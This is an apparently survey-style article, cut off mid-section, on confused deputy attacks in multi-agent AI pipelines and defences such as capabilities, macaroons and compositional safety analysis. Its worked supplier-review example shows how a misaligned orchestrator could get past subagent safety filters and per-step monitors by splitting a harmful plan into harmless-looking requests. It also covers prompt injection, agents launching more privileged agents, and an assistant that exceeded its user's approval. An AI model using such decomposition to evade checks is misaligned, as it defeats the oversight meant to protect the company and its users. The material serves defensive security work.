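# Confused Deputy Attacks in Multi-Agent AI Pipelines with Safety-Filtered Subagents

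## The confused deputy and how AI pipelines recreate it

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a caller who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident on a shared computer. Programmers have run into the same fault many times since, notably on the web. It now appears in software built from several AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and act on it through tools such as file access or email. In a multi-agent pipeline, an agent called the orchestrator receives the whole task and assigns parts of it to other agents, called subagents, which often have their own tools and credentials.

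Developers usually train the models behind subagents to refuse harmful requests. An orchestrator that itself pursues a harmful plan (an unaligned orchestrator) can try to get round this by asking each subagent only for something that looks ordinary. Only some of these plans are confused deputy attacks in Hardy's sense. The others may do just as much damage, and a defence that stops one kind can be useless against the other.

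### Hardy's compiler

Hardy sets the story, which he calls "nearly true", about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Staff had set it up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory.

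Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then requested write access to BILL from the operating system. Because the compiler had its license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No permission check failed. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, which staff had deliberately given it. It did not check whether the customer had any right to BILL, because the customer had supplied only a file name, which carries no rights, and the request came from the compiler.

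Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. Rejecting BILL by name would require someone to keep a list of every sensitive file. The output code was correct when the programmers finished it and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler a license for an unrelated purpose.

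Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Customers lend their authority to any program they run, and the license supplied the rest. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and other things besides files needed protecting. Meanwhile, the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a file and carry the right to use it.

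The underlying condition is usually called ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that its user exercises but does not select. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it qualifies. When a program opens a file on a Unix system, it gives a name but no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails on the program's standing rights. Those rights apply to every request the program makes, whoever the request is for. The compiler's license was ambient in this sense. Staff granted it for STAT, but it also covered BILL when a user supplied that name.

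Miller and colleagues note that the compiler was meant to have all the access it used. It used that access for the wrong purpose, so taking it away would also have broken the statistics.

### The parts of an AI pipeline

A pipeline of AI agents has more layers than Tymshare's computer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes five. The user is at the top and makes the request that starts the work. The operator is the organisation that configures the agents, sets policy and installs credentials. The orchestrator comes next, then the subagents, and finally the tools, such as databases, mailboxes and payment services.

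In a typical pipeline, the user types a goal in plain language, and the orchestrator breaks it into subtasks and writes each one as a message to a subagent. The subagent's model reads the message, along with any standing instructions and memory, and produces a structured tool call. Ordinary software around the model then executes the call with a credential the operator has provided, and the service that receives the call checks the credential.

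That last check has much the same weakness as Tymshare's. Some credentials are API keys, secret strings that grant access to whoever holds them. Others are OAuth tokens, which let one service act on a user's account at another and carry "scopes" such as permission to read files. Such a scope does not record which task the reading is for or who should receive the result. Context also tends to be lost as agents delegate work. Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator may give a subagent only a partial description of the task, and the subagent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service then has no way to determine whom the agent is acting for.

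The subagent is not much better placed. *When Context Gets Root*, a 2026 study of agent software, reports that common products place a delegated task in the subagent's context as a user-level message. The orchestrator's words therefore have the same standing as a user's. Models are also generally not trained to question the authority behind a prompt, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues.

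A safety filter is any mechanism that makes a subagent refuse harmful requests, such as refusal training or a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs. It responds to a request's content, and possibly to the surrounding conversation. Opening the payroll file is ordinary office work, and a filter that refused such a request would be useless in an accounts department. The credential check covers the subagent's rights and the filter covers the apparent harmfulness of the request, so both can miss the question that mattered at Tymshare, which was whether the caller had a right to the thing requested.

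Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents for parallel subtasks. However, products in which an orchestrator coordinates specialised agents across departments were already on the market.

### A test for confused deputies

People use "confused deputy" loosely, and a stricter definition helps. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published one in March 2026. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where a pair (x, y) in R means that x has permission to access or influence y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent uses a resource at a caller's request and

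(caller, resource) ∉ R, while (agent, resource) ∈ R.

Their example is an employee who asks an assistant to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the assistant has access for administrative work. It runs the query with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's. Hardy's case follows the same pattern, since the compiler had a right to BILL that the customer lacked.

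Siu and colleagues wrote the test for one agent that serves one user, and they note that their permission graph would need extending to describe chains of delegation. Treating the orchestrator as the caller therefore extends their test. It also requires a choice between the orchestrator and the user that doesn't arise with a single agent. Suppose a finance director, who may see payroll, asks a pipeline for something unrelated to pay, and a subagent opens the payroll file anyway. If the director counts as the caller, there is no violation under the test. If the orchestrator counts as the caller, and the company gave it rights only to the documents for this task, the subagent is a confused deputy. The second reading is better where the orchestrator may be the adversary, because otherwise a senior user's rights would excuse anything the orchestrator did in that user's name.

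The test also depends on what an agent is permitted to do, rather than on who holds the password. An orchestrator with no login for a website can still have permission to "influence" it, if the company has authorised it to have things posted there. Otherwise, every useful handover to a specialist with its own credentials would count as an attack.

One agent can make another its confused deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a paper from January 2026, demonstrates this with a search agent that had no access to a door-lock tool but got a trusted agent with access to unlock the door.

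Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which no suitable deputy exists yet. An agent without a permission configures and launches a new agent that has the permission, then delegates the forbidden action to it. The test gives the same result, since the launching agent lacks the right and the launched one has it. An agent free to create a payroll-reading subagent in effect has payroll access, but the company probably didn't mean to grant that, and inspecting the orchestrator's own permissions would not reveal it. The variant needs a platform on which new agents can get rights that their creator lacks, for instance from a preset role. Under attenuation, an agent can pass on only the rights it has, in equal or narrower form, so the orchestrator could not give a subagent payroll access.

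### Where the trouble starts

Three things can make a pipeline act against its owner's interests: a user who requests an action they lack permission for, outside content that hijacks an agent, and a misaligned orchestrator. All three can lead to the same tool call, which is one reason writers conflate them.

The closest match to Hardy's customer is a user who asks an agent to do something they lack the rights to do themselves. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, describes an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on a company's machines. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. Checking that person's own rights before each action would have prevented the deletion.

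In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads outside content that contains hidden instructions and follows them. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user lets an orchestrator summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without the user's read-only limit, and the payment goes through on a valid credential. *Delegation Without Trust*, a September 2026 analysis, uses "confused deputy" for this situation, in which injected content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal.

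Siu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from confused deputy attacks. They define prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that fails to serve the user's task. Both conditions matter, because a cooking agent that reads "bake at 350°F" on a recipe site is following an outside instruction and should do so. Calling prompt injection a confused deputy attack is defensible if the author of the hostile message counts as the caller, since that person presumably has no right to make payments from the company's account. But this looser usage hides a practical difference, which is that an injection leaves hostile text somewhere in the pipeline's input, where a defender can at least look for it.

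If the orchestrator is unaligned, there may be no such text to find. The user may be honest and fully authorized, and the documents may be clean. The agent that divides the work has the harmful aim, which may come from its training, from tampering or from its operator's instructions. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith concede that imperfect training could produce a model with harmful values. Agents already exceed their instructions in milder ways. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an assistant that, while making a booking, removed another customer from a gym's waiting list without its user's explicit approval.

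Much of the careful work on authorisation assumes a weaker opponent than a hostile orchestrator, which writes every subagent's instructions and can choose how much of the plan each one sees. Surapani and colleagues treat models as unreliable rather than malicious, and they mostly leave tampering with a model's weights or training out of scope. Siu and colleagues also exclude training-time manipulation, although they define "agentic misalignment", in which the agent itself is the source of an objective that nobody authorised. Defences designed for an honest but gullible orchestrator may still work against a hostile one, but their designers have not necessarily shown that they do.

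The door-lock demonstration also worked when injected content started it instead of the search agent's own instructions. A subagent may be unable to tell a hijacked orchestrator from an unaligned one, because both send it plausible requests worded as if they came from a user. Experiments on hijacked pipelines therefore provide some evidence about unaligned ones, at least from the point where the orchestrator passes a request to the subagent.

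### The supplier review

In an invented example, a company uses a pipeline to prepare a review of its suppliers. An orchestrator directs three safety-filtered subagents: a reader, a formatter and a publisher. The reader can open both contracts and payroll because the company also uses it for other jobs. The formatter edits text. The publisher posts to a portal that outsiders can see, so the portal is a sink, meaning a place data can be sent. For this task, the orchestrator has the right to use the text of the contracts and to have delivery dates from them posted on the portal, but it has no right to payroll.

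In plan A, the orchestrator requests the payroll file from the reader, with the same wording as any other document request. The reader uses its credential to open the file and returns the contents.

In plan B, the orchestrator leaves payroll alone. It asks the reader for the contracts and has the formatter draw up a summary that contains delivery dates and the confidential prices the company pays. Then it has the publisher post the summary, which lets competitors read the prices.

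| Plan | Request | Orchestrator has the right? | Subagent has the right? | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reader opens payroll | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Reader opens contracts | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Formatter puts dates and prices into one text | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Publisher posts a text to the portal | Yes | Yes | No |

Plan A is a confused deputy problem in the strict sense. The reader corresponds to the compiler, and the payroll file corresponds to BILL. The violation happens at one identifiable step, and checking the orchestrator's right to the file at that step would prevent it.

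Every step in plan B is permitted, and the steps are harmful only in combination. The company's staff know that its prices are confidential, but the permissions in the example do not express this. The reader may access whole contracts, and the publisher may publish whatever text it receives. Checks on who may call what therefore cannot catch plan B. Siu and colleagues have a separate property, data isolation, under which information may move only from sources to destinations that the permission set pairs together. It would catch plan B if the company had listed prices and delivery dates as separate sources, and if something in the pipeline tracked which words in the summary came from which source.

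The literature supports the split between the two plans. Surapani and colleagues list confused deputies and data exfiltration as separate threats, and describe exfiltration as permitted read access combined with a tool that sends data. Their example is reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where no rule forbids either act alone. Siu and colleagues list harm from individually harmless steps as an open problem. In one of their cases, an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared code folder and later, for an unrelated reason, opens the folder to everyone.

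Hardy also touches on this when he mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse, which is a program that abuses the authority a user gives it by running it. Plan B is closer to a Trojan horse than to Hardy's compiler, because the company gave the orchestrator real authority over contracts and postings, and the orchestrator used it for something the company did not want.

Because of this difference, the two plans need different defences. The defence against plan A is to pass authority between agents so that the orchestrator's requests carry only the orchestrator's own rights. This does not stop plan B, because those rights already cover every request in it. A defence against plan B has to account for what permitted steps can do in combination.

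## What passing authority as capabilities guarantees

Plan A works because the reader has its own right to open payroll and uses it for anyone who asks. Under a capability system, the reader would have no such right, and each request would have to include that right. Hardy recommended capabilities in 1988, and Miller's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), set out the rules in detail as the object-capability model.

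In this model, a running system is a network of objects. Each object consists of code and a set of references to other objects, and it can affect another object only by sending a message along a reference. References are capabilities in Hardy's sense, so holding one is enough to use the object. An object gives another object a right by sending it a reference in a message. Many programming languages already come close to this model, but to fit it they must also forbid some shortcuts, such as turning an ordinary number into a reference, which C++ allows.

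Suppose a reader agent has a reference to a folder of contracts. Miller's rules leave only four ways it could have got it:

- **Initial conditions.** The reader had the reference from the start, for example because staff set it up that way.
- **Parenthood.** The reader created the folder, and at that moment nothing else had a reference to it.
- **Endowment.** An agent that already had the reference created the reader and supplied the reference at its creation.
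- **Introduction.** An agent with references to both the reader and the folder sent the reader a message containing the folder's reference.

Learning the folder's name does not give an object access to it. Miller summarizes the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, none can ever form, because no object can introduce one group to the other.

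### Repairing the compiler

At Tymshare, the customer typed a file name and the compiler supplied the right to write there. In a capability system, the customer gives the compiler a reference to the output file that includes the right to write to it, and the compiler uses that reference to write the debugging output. Staff give the compiler a separate reference to STAT for its statistics, so it no longer needs a license for the whole directory.

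A customer with no right to BILL now has no capability for it to pass to the compiler, so the compiler doesn't need a list of sensitive files or a check on file names. If someone with a right to BILL asks for output there, the compiler writes it, which solves Hardy's problem with people who had legitimate access to SYSX.

The repair still depends on how the programmer writes the compiler. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys and point out that a program that tries every key on its ring until a door opens can still be a confused deputy. Capabilities let the compiler keep the customer's key separate from its own, but it still has to use the customer's key for the customer's output and its own key for the statistics.

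### Narrowing, withdrawing and confining access

A plain reference gives full and permanent access. To grant less, the holder passes on a reference to a different object that forwards only some messages to the original. For example, the holder can grant read-only access to a file by passing on a reference to an object that answers read requests and has no way to write. This is the basic form of attenuation, and it needs no help from an administrator.

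Withdrawing access works in a similar way, using a design that David Redell published in 1974. The orchestrator creates a forwarder and a switch that controls it, then gives the reader the forwarder and keeps the switch. The reader uses the forwarder as if it were the folder. When the orchestrator turns the switch off, the reader still has the forwarder, but messages sent through it no longer reach the folder. This also cuts off anyone the reader passed the forwarder to, since the reader never had a direct reference to the folder to pass on.

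If the folder replies to a message with a direct reference to itself, the reader can bypass the forwarder. Miller prevents this with a "membrane", which wraps every reference that crosses in either direction, so that one switch can disable all the wrappers. The membrane leaves plain data unwrapped, because revocation can't take back information a reader already has, such as a copy of a contract.

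Confinement means running an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass the data back to its maker. Miller compares it to buying a calculator from a manufacturer one does not trust, where the buyer can see that no wires come out of the box. In software, the maker supplies only the code and the customer supplies every reference, so the program starts with only the connections the customer chose. By the same reasoning, a company can confine a subagent that it starts itself, but not one that a vendor already has running elsewhere, because that subagent may have connections the company cannot inspect. Miller's result covers only the system's ordinary channels, not covert ones.

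Confinement also fails if the platform gives a program rights that its creator did not grant. Miller calls names in a program's code "magic names" if the system connects them to real resources regardless of what the program's creator intended. Java has some, which is one reason it does not count as an object-capability language. An agent platform has the same defect if it gives every new agent the rights of a preset role. The variant that Reid and colleagues describe, where an agent launches a more powerful one, depends on this defect.

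### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes permission from authority, which security reviews often conflate. Permission is a program's direct right to act on something, while authority covers every effect the program can cause, including through other programs. In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not, but Alice writes whatever text Bob sends her. Bob therefore has authority over the file without having permission to write to it.

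The orchestrator in plan A is in Bob's position. It has no permission for payroll, so a review of its permissions would show nothing wrong, but it has authority over payroll as long as the reader opens any file it names.

Nobody can calculate authority exactly, because it depends on what every program will do, so Miller overestimates it. The crudest way is to assume that each program will do anything its references allow, and then trace what could reach what. If the trace finds no path from the orchestrator to payroll, none exists, but a path it does find may still be harmless. A finer estimate also takes into account how certain trusted programs behave, such as the fact that Redell's forwarder does not give out the reference inside it.

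If no path of references leads to the payroll file, the orchestrator cannot get it, whatever the reader does. A company that relies instead on the reader's safety training to make it refuse has to predict how a language model will respond to wording that an adversary chose. Miller advises using the crude estimate for any program one does not rely on, and in a pipeline that may have an unaligned orchestrator, the models are the obvious programs to treat this way.

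### Macaroons

Agents in a pipeline often run on different machines and call services over a network, where no single operating system can protect the references, so they need a token that does the same job. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed one. Anyone who has the token can use it, as with a web cookie, but any holder can also add restrictions to it.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a message, and the code does not reveal the key. The service that owns the resource keeps a root key K. It creates a token by choosing an identifier n and computing a first signature:

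s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

To add a restriction c, a holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature, so a holder who passes on a restricted token does not pass on the earlier signature.

In the supplier review from the previous section, the user logs in to the company's document service, which creates a token that covers everything the user may open. The user's software restricts the token to reading contracts and sends it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then restricts it to one contract and sends it to the reader.

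| Holder | Restrictions in the token | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| User's software | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, n) |
| Orchestrator | folder = contracts; operation = read | s₂ = HMAC(HMAC(s₀, "folder = contracts"), "operation = read") |
| Reader | folder = contracts; operation = read; file = contract 17 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "file = contract 17") |

When the reader requests contract 17, it presents the token. The service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

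The orchestrator cannot widen its token. Removing "folder = contracts" would leave a token whose correct signature is HMAC(s₀, "operation = read"), but the orchestrator does not have s₀ and could not recover it from s₂ without breaking HMAC. Adding "folder = payroll" would not help, since no file is in both folders. López-Alt (2013) studied the scheme formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues credit that work with complete security proofs for three versions of the scheme.

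Each restriction binds only the agents that receive the token afterwards. The orchestrator still has s₂ after it sends s₃ to the reader, and it can give s₂ to any other agent. If the user's software leaves a copy of s₀ in a log the orchestrator can read, the orchestrator can bypass all the later restrictions by using s₀.

Narrowing a token at every step takes very little computation. On the server Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, the kind of operation public-key certificates depend on, took 458. The tradeoff is that only the service with the root key can check a macaroon. A pipeline that uses a document service and a web portal therefore needs a separate original token from each, unless it uses the slower public-key version.

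A holder can also add a restriction that a third party must confirm. For example, the user's software could require a confirmation, valid for about a minute, from an approval service. If the service stops issuing confirmations, the token soon stops working for everyone down the chain, which has the same effect as Redell's switch.

In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread from March 2026, Miller considers macaroons close enough to capabilities. But a macaroon is a string of characters, which makes confinement weaker than in the object-capability model, where a reference can travel only along another reference. A well-known argument from 1984 holds that capability systems cannot stop secrets leaking downwards, and Miller and colleagues accept that this is correct for systems that do not distinguish capabilities from data. A string can travel wherever text can, so a language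 model that can read such a token can copy it into any message it writes. It is safer for the software around the model to keep the token and attach it to calls, and for the token to include a restriction to one machine or connection.

### Plan A with capabilities

Suppose the company has set this up, so that the orchestrator has a token for reading contracts and no agent working on the supplier review has any other rights at the document service. The orchestrator then asks the reader for the payroll file, in the same ordinary wording as before.

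The reader's safety filter lets the request through, and the reader's model calls the document service with the token it received. The signature is valid, but the token covers only the contracts folder, which does not contain payroll, so the service refuses. Plan A fails here even if the reader was completely deceived, because the reader has no right of its own for the orchestrator to use.

To try again, the orchestrator needs a payroll capability, and Miller lists four ways to get one. The orchestrator did not start with one, the agent that created it did not supply one, and it cannot become the creator of a file that already exists. The remaining route is introduction. Another agent that has a payroll capability and can send messages to the orchestrator or the reader would have to pass the capability on or use it on request. A company checking the design can therefore concentrate on agents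 that have payroll access and are in contact with this pipeline.

The reader can still do payroll work in other jobs. Each payroll job supplies its own payroll token to a separate instance of the reader that runs only for that job.

### What the guarantee depends on

Subagents must not keep standing credentials for anything the task could misuse. If the company introduces tokens but leaves the reader's old password in place as a fallback, the reader can open payroll with the password and plan A works as before. A less obvious version of this mistake involves only capabilities. In a reply to Karp (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy*, William Leslie describes how a deputy can store its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. A reader that saves tokens from all its jobs and picks whichever matches the requested file name has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler. Memory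 is a related problem, because the rules limit access to objects, not what an agent already knows. A reader that remembers salaries from last week's payroll job can repeat them without a capability.

Every action must also pass a check. With macaroons, the service does this check, so any service that accepts requests without a token can be used to bypass the system. A subagent with a general command line or a browser already logged in to the company's systems may have several ways to do this. One remedy is a reference monitor, a component outside the model that allows or denies actions, but it helps only with actions that go through it.

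Finally, the first grant of authority for the task, called the root grant, has to come from outside the orchestrator. In the example, the user's software wrote "folder = contracts" before the orchestrator received anything. If the orchestrator created the first token instead, it could write "folder = payroll" and pass the token to the reader. The document service would recompute the chain, find the signature valid and every restriction satisfied, and open the file. The payroll data would be exposed even though every agent after the first had narrowed its rights correctly.

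An orchestrator could get this power by holding the root key, which, as Birgisson and colleagues warn, lets its holder change a macaroon and its restrictions at will. It could also get it simply by acting within the user's logged-in session, if it can request a token with any scope. A finance director's orchestrator would then have the director's access to payroll, even for a job unrelated to pay. As a compromise, the orchestrator could propose the grant and the user could approve it, but the protection would then depend on how carefully the user checks the list.

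If the orchestrator creates the root grant, the company loses its protection against the orchestrator itself, but a subagent hijacked by outside content still cannot exceed the authority in the token it received.

Miller's crude estimate of authority gives a compact way to put all this. Let G be everything the root grant covers, and S everything that the subagents within the orchestrator's reach can use with rights of their own. If every action passes a check, then, apart from new things the agents create for themselves,

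orchestrator's authority ⊆ G ∪ S.

When the subagents' standing rights, S, include nothing relevant, the orchestrator is limited to G. But if the orchestrator writes the root grant, it chooses G, so the limit gives little protection. A careless root grant is also dangerous. If the user grants "all company documents", G includes payroll, and opening it is no longer a confused deputy attack.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

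Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not rule out all confused deputy attacks, at least on a broad definition of the problem, although writers on capabilities have sometimes suggested that they do. The proof uses a small artificial programming language in which each piece of code runs with some party's authority and each memory location has an owner. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written the same value there directly.

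Capabilities protect the compiler in this language because a customer cannot hand over a reference to BILL. But in one of the proof's other cases, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. The program already has the reference to the protected location, so the attacker doesn't need to supply one and only chooses the value. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text reaches a database through a web server. In another case, the program writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location, depending on a true-or-false value the attacker controls.

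A subagent added to the supplier review could have the same weakness. Suppose it uses its own right to edit the company's list of approved suppliers to remove any supplier with a bad review. The orchestrator has no right to edit the list and never asks for an edit, but if it writes a false bad review, the subagent removes the supplier.

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities are enough when trusted code neither contains nor can find in memory any reference to a location that the attacker wants to change but has no right to write to. This is close to the condition that subagents keep no relevant standing credentials, or that S adds nothing to G. Rajani and colleagues consider their condition so strict that it makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. That seems right for the agent with the supplier list, which must edit the list to do its job. The condition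 is much less of a problem for the reader, which opens files only on behalf of others and can work entirely with their tokens. The theorems are about who can change data, while plan A is about who can read it, so they apply to plan A only by analogy.

Their alternative is to track where values come from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks any write that would put a low-trust value in a protected place. The full version also follows influence through branches in the code. It prevents every attack in their language without requiring the strict condition, but it also blocks some harmless programs. In their ten examples, it halts all five attacks and two of the five harmless programs. Programmers can exempt code where outside influence is intended, such as a bill that depends on the size of the customer's program, but the guarantee does not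 cover exempted code.

Capability advocates accept much of this in their replies. Miller and colleagues had already written in 2003 that removing ambient authority helps to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it. In July 2026, Karp asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. Miller answered that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to identify resources, but called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet. Miller offered a rule of thumb that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids "rights amplification", which means combining capabilities to get access that none of them gives separately.

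Part of the disagreement is about what "confused deputy" means. In the March thread, Karp defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else", and rejects the common view that badly checked input is an example. By that definition, the agent with the supplier list is not a confused deputy, because it edits a list that the company assigned to it. The orchestrator can still get a supplier removed by writing a false review, and checking tokens would not prevent this.

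## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Capabilities stop plan A but not plan B, in which a series of permitted steps puts confidential prices on the portal. Two proofs published in 2026 explain why testing subagents more thoroughly or checking each request more strictly can fail to fix this. One is about what agents can reach together, and the other is about what a monitor can decide without reading the messages it lets through.

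### Harmless abilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system as a set of abilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and a list of rules. Under each rule, certain abilities together make another one available. The designer also lists forbidden abilities, and an agent counts as safe if no sequence of rules leads from its own abilities to a forbidden one.

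Spera proves that two safe agents can be unsafe together, using an example with three abilities. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂, and there is a single rule that leads to the forbidden ability f:

{u₁, u₂} → f

Neither agent can apply the rule alone, but together they have both prerequisites and reach f. This can happen only when a rule has more than one prerequisite. If every rule had just one, any route to f would be a chain starting from a single ability, and the agent with that ability could follow it alone.

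Spera finds what a group can reach by computing the "closure" of its abilities. The computation starts with all the members' abilities, applies every rule whose prerequisites are all in the set, adds the results, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. The group is unsafe if the final set contains anything forbidden. If a program keeps a count of each rule's missing prerequisites, its running time grows in proportion to the size of the system's description.

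For plan B, let t be the ability to get the text of the contracts, e the ability to edit text, and p the ability to post text to the portal. Let w be a finished summary with prices in it, and f the forbidden result, prices on the portal. Two rules describe the plan:

{t, e} → w

{w, p} → f

| Group | Starts with | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Reaches f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | t | Nothing | – | No |
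| Formatter | e | Nothing | – | No |
| Publisher | p | Nothing | – | No |
| Reader and formatter | t, e | w | Nothing | No |
| Reader and publisher | t, p | Nothing | – | No |
| All three | t, e, p | w | f | Yes |

The computation finds plan B, but it wrongly clears the reader and the publisher as a pair. The publisher posts any text it receives, so the orchestrator could skip the formatter and have the publisher post a whole contract. The computation missed this because nobody wrote the rule {t, p} → f. A company that uses the closure has to list both the outcomes it forbids and the combinations that lead to them, and a gap or error in either list can make the result wrong.

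The closure also raises false alarms. It flags an honest supplier review that posts only delivery dates, because the review needs the same three abilities. Like Miller's crude estimate of authority, the closure covers everything that could happen, whatever the agents actually do. The company therefore has to remove or narrow one of the abilities to clear the flag, because better-behaved subagents wouldn't change the result.

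### How much the theorem proves

Spera calls the example intentionally minimal and concedes that the underlying fact is not new. Logicians knew of the same structure in the 1970s, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine separate rights. Spera states the fact for AI agents and adds a usable computation.

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 trajectories (records of multi-tool tasks) from two public benchmarks, and found at least one in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. These are ordinary dependencies, such as a travel agent needing both flight and hotel results before it can work out the best price. The figure suggests that a safety analysis which follows one prerequisite at a time would misdescribe much of what agents do, but it doesn't measure how many combinations are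 dangerous. For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and people checked only a tenth of the sample.

Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. Spera states that extra abilities bring diminishing gains, but in the three-ability example, adding u₂ alone gains one ability, while adding it after u₁ gains two (u₂ and f). Spera also states that it is computationally hard to decide whether a set is unsafe but would become safe if any one member were removed. This takes only one closure computation for the whole set and one more with each member left out. Neither error affects the example or the closure.

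Checking components one by one can give a formal guarantee for the whole, but only for some properties. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) studies this for confidentiality. Many properties are lost when two systems that each satisfy them are connected, but some are preserved. One of these is Noninference, which means that if you delete all the secret activity from any possible run of the system, what remains is also a possible run, so an outsider cannot tell whether there was any secret activity. Systems that each satisfy Noninference still satisfy it when connected in a chain, even if outputs feed back as inputs.

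Widely used security properties do not always hold when components are combined. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that the condition enforced by several practical programming tools fails when two programs that meet it run side by side. A property strict enough to hold may prevent a component from doing its job. For example, a subagent that returns whole contracts cannot keep its output independent of the prices in them.

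### Checks that see one step

A company can run the closure before work starts, but checking each step as it happens is more common. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a perfectly accurate step-by-step check can fail. In the paper's simplest case, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each one passes, but together they come to $270, which is over the daily limit. Tuning the check would not help, because the check has no access to the day's total.

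Nobody is hostile in that example or in their insurance case. An insurer's policy is to refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000, before a later document adds $75,000, and the step that produces the final figure doesn't have the rule. Information is split similarly in plan B. The reader can see that the prices come from confidential contracts but not where they will end up, and the publisher can see the destination but not the origin of the text.

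A safety check may also need a record of what the agent has already done. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that may either change a piece of software or redirect live traffic to it, but must not expose the public to unreviewed code. Redirecting traffic is allowed if the agent has left the software alone, but forbidden if it has just changed it. A check without memory receives the same request in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

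The argument is older than agent pipelines. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made it about chatbots whose developers filter their answers. A filter of this kind decides whether a single text belongs to a set of permitted texts. Suppose a forbidden text w consists of permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ, arranged according to a structure S:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

If a user asks for each piece in a separate conversation, the filter checks every piece but never S, and it lets them all through. Glukhov and colleagues cite an earlier version from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots together poison a person through actions that each robot thinks are innocent.

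They also say the attack fails unless the user already knows the structure and the pieces supply something the user lacks. A model that outputs single letters reveals nothing, because the user would need the forbidden text to put them in order. Having to know the structure is less of an obstacle in a pipeline, since the orchestrator's job is to work out the structure of a task. The subagents' tools also act on the pieces directly, so nobody has to assemble them by hand.

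Glukhov and colleagues did not study filters that judge a model's inputs and outputs together, but they expected such filters to remain vulnerable to this attack. They recommended treating it as a security problem and using tools such as access control. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), sets a limit on how much forbidden information an adversary can expect to gain over a series of answers, instead of judging each answer separately.

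### A permitted sink that outsiders can see

The other 2026 proof concerns the step where plan B causes harm. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) builds a reference monitor for delegated rights and proves a limit on every monitor of the same general type. Such a monitor decides on each action using its holder, purpose, data labels, operation and sink, and the chain of grants behind it. It ignores the message's content and how much data it contains.

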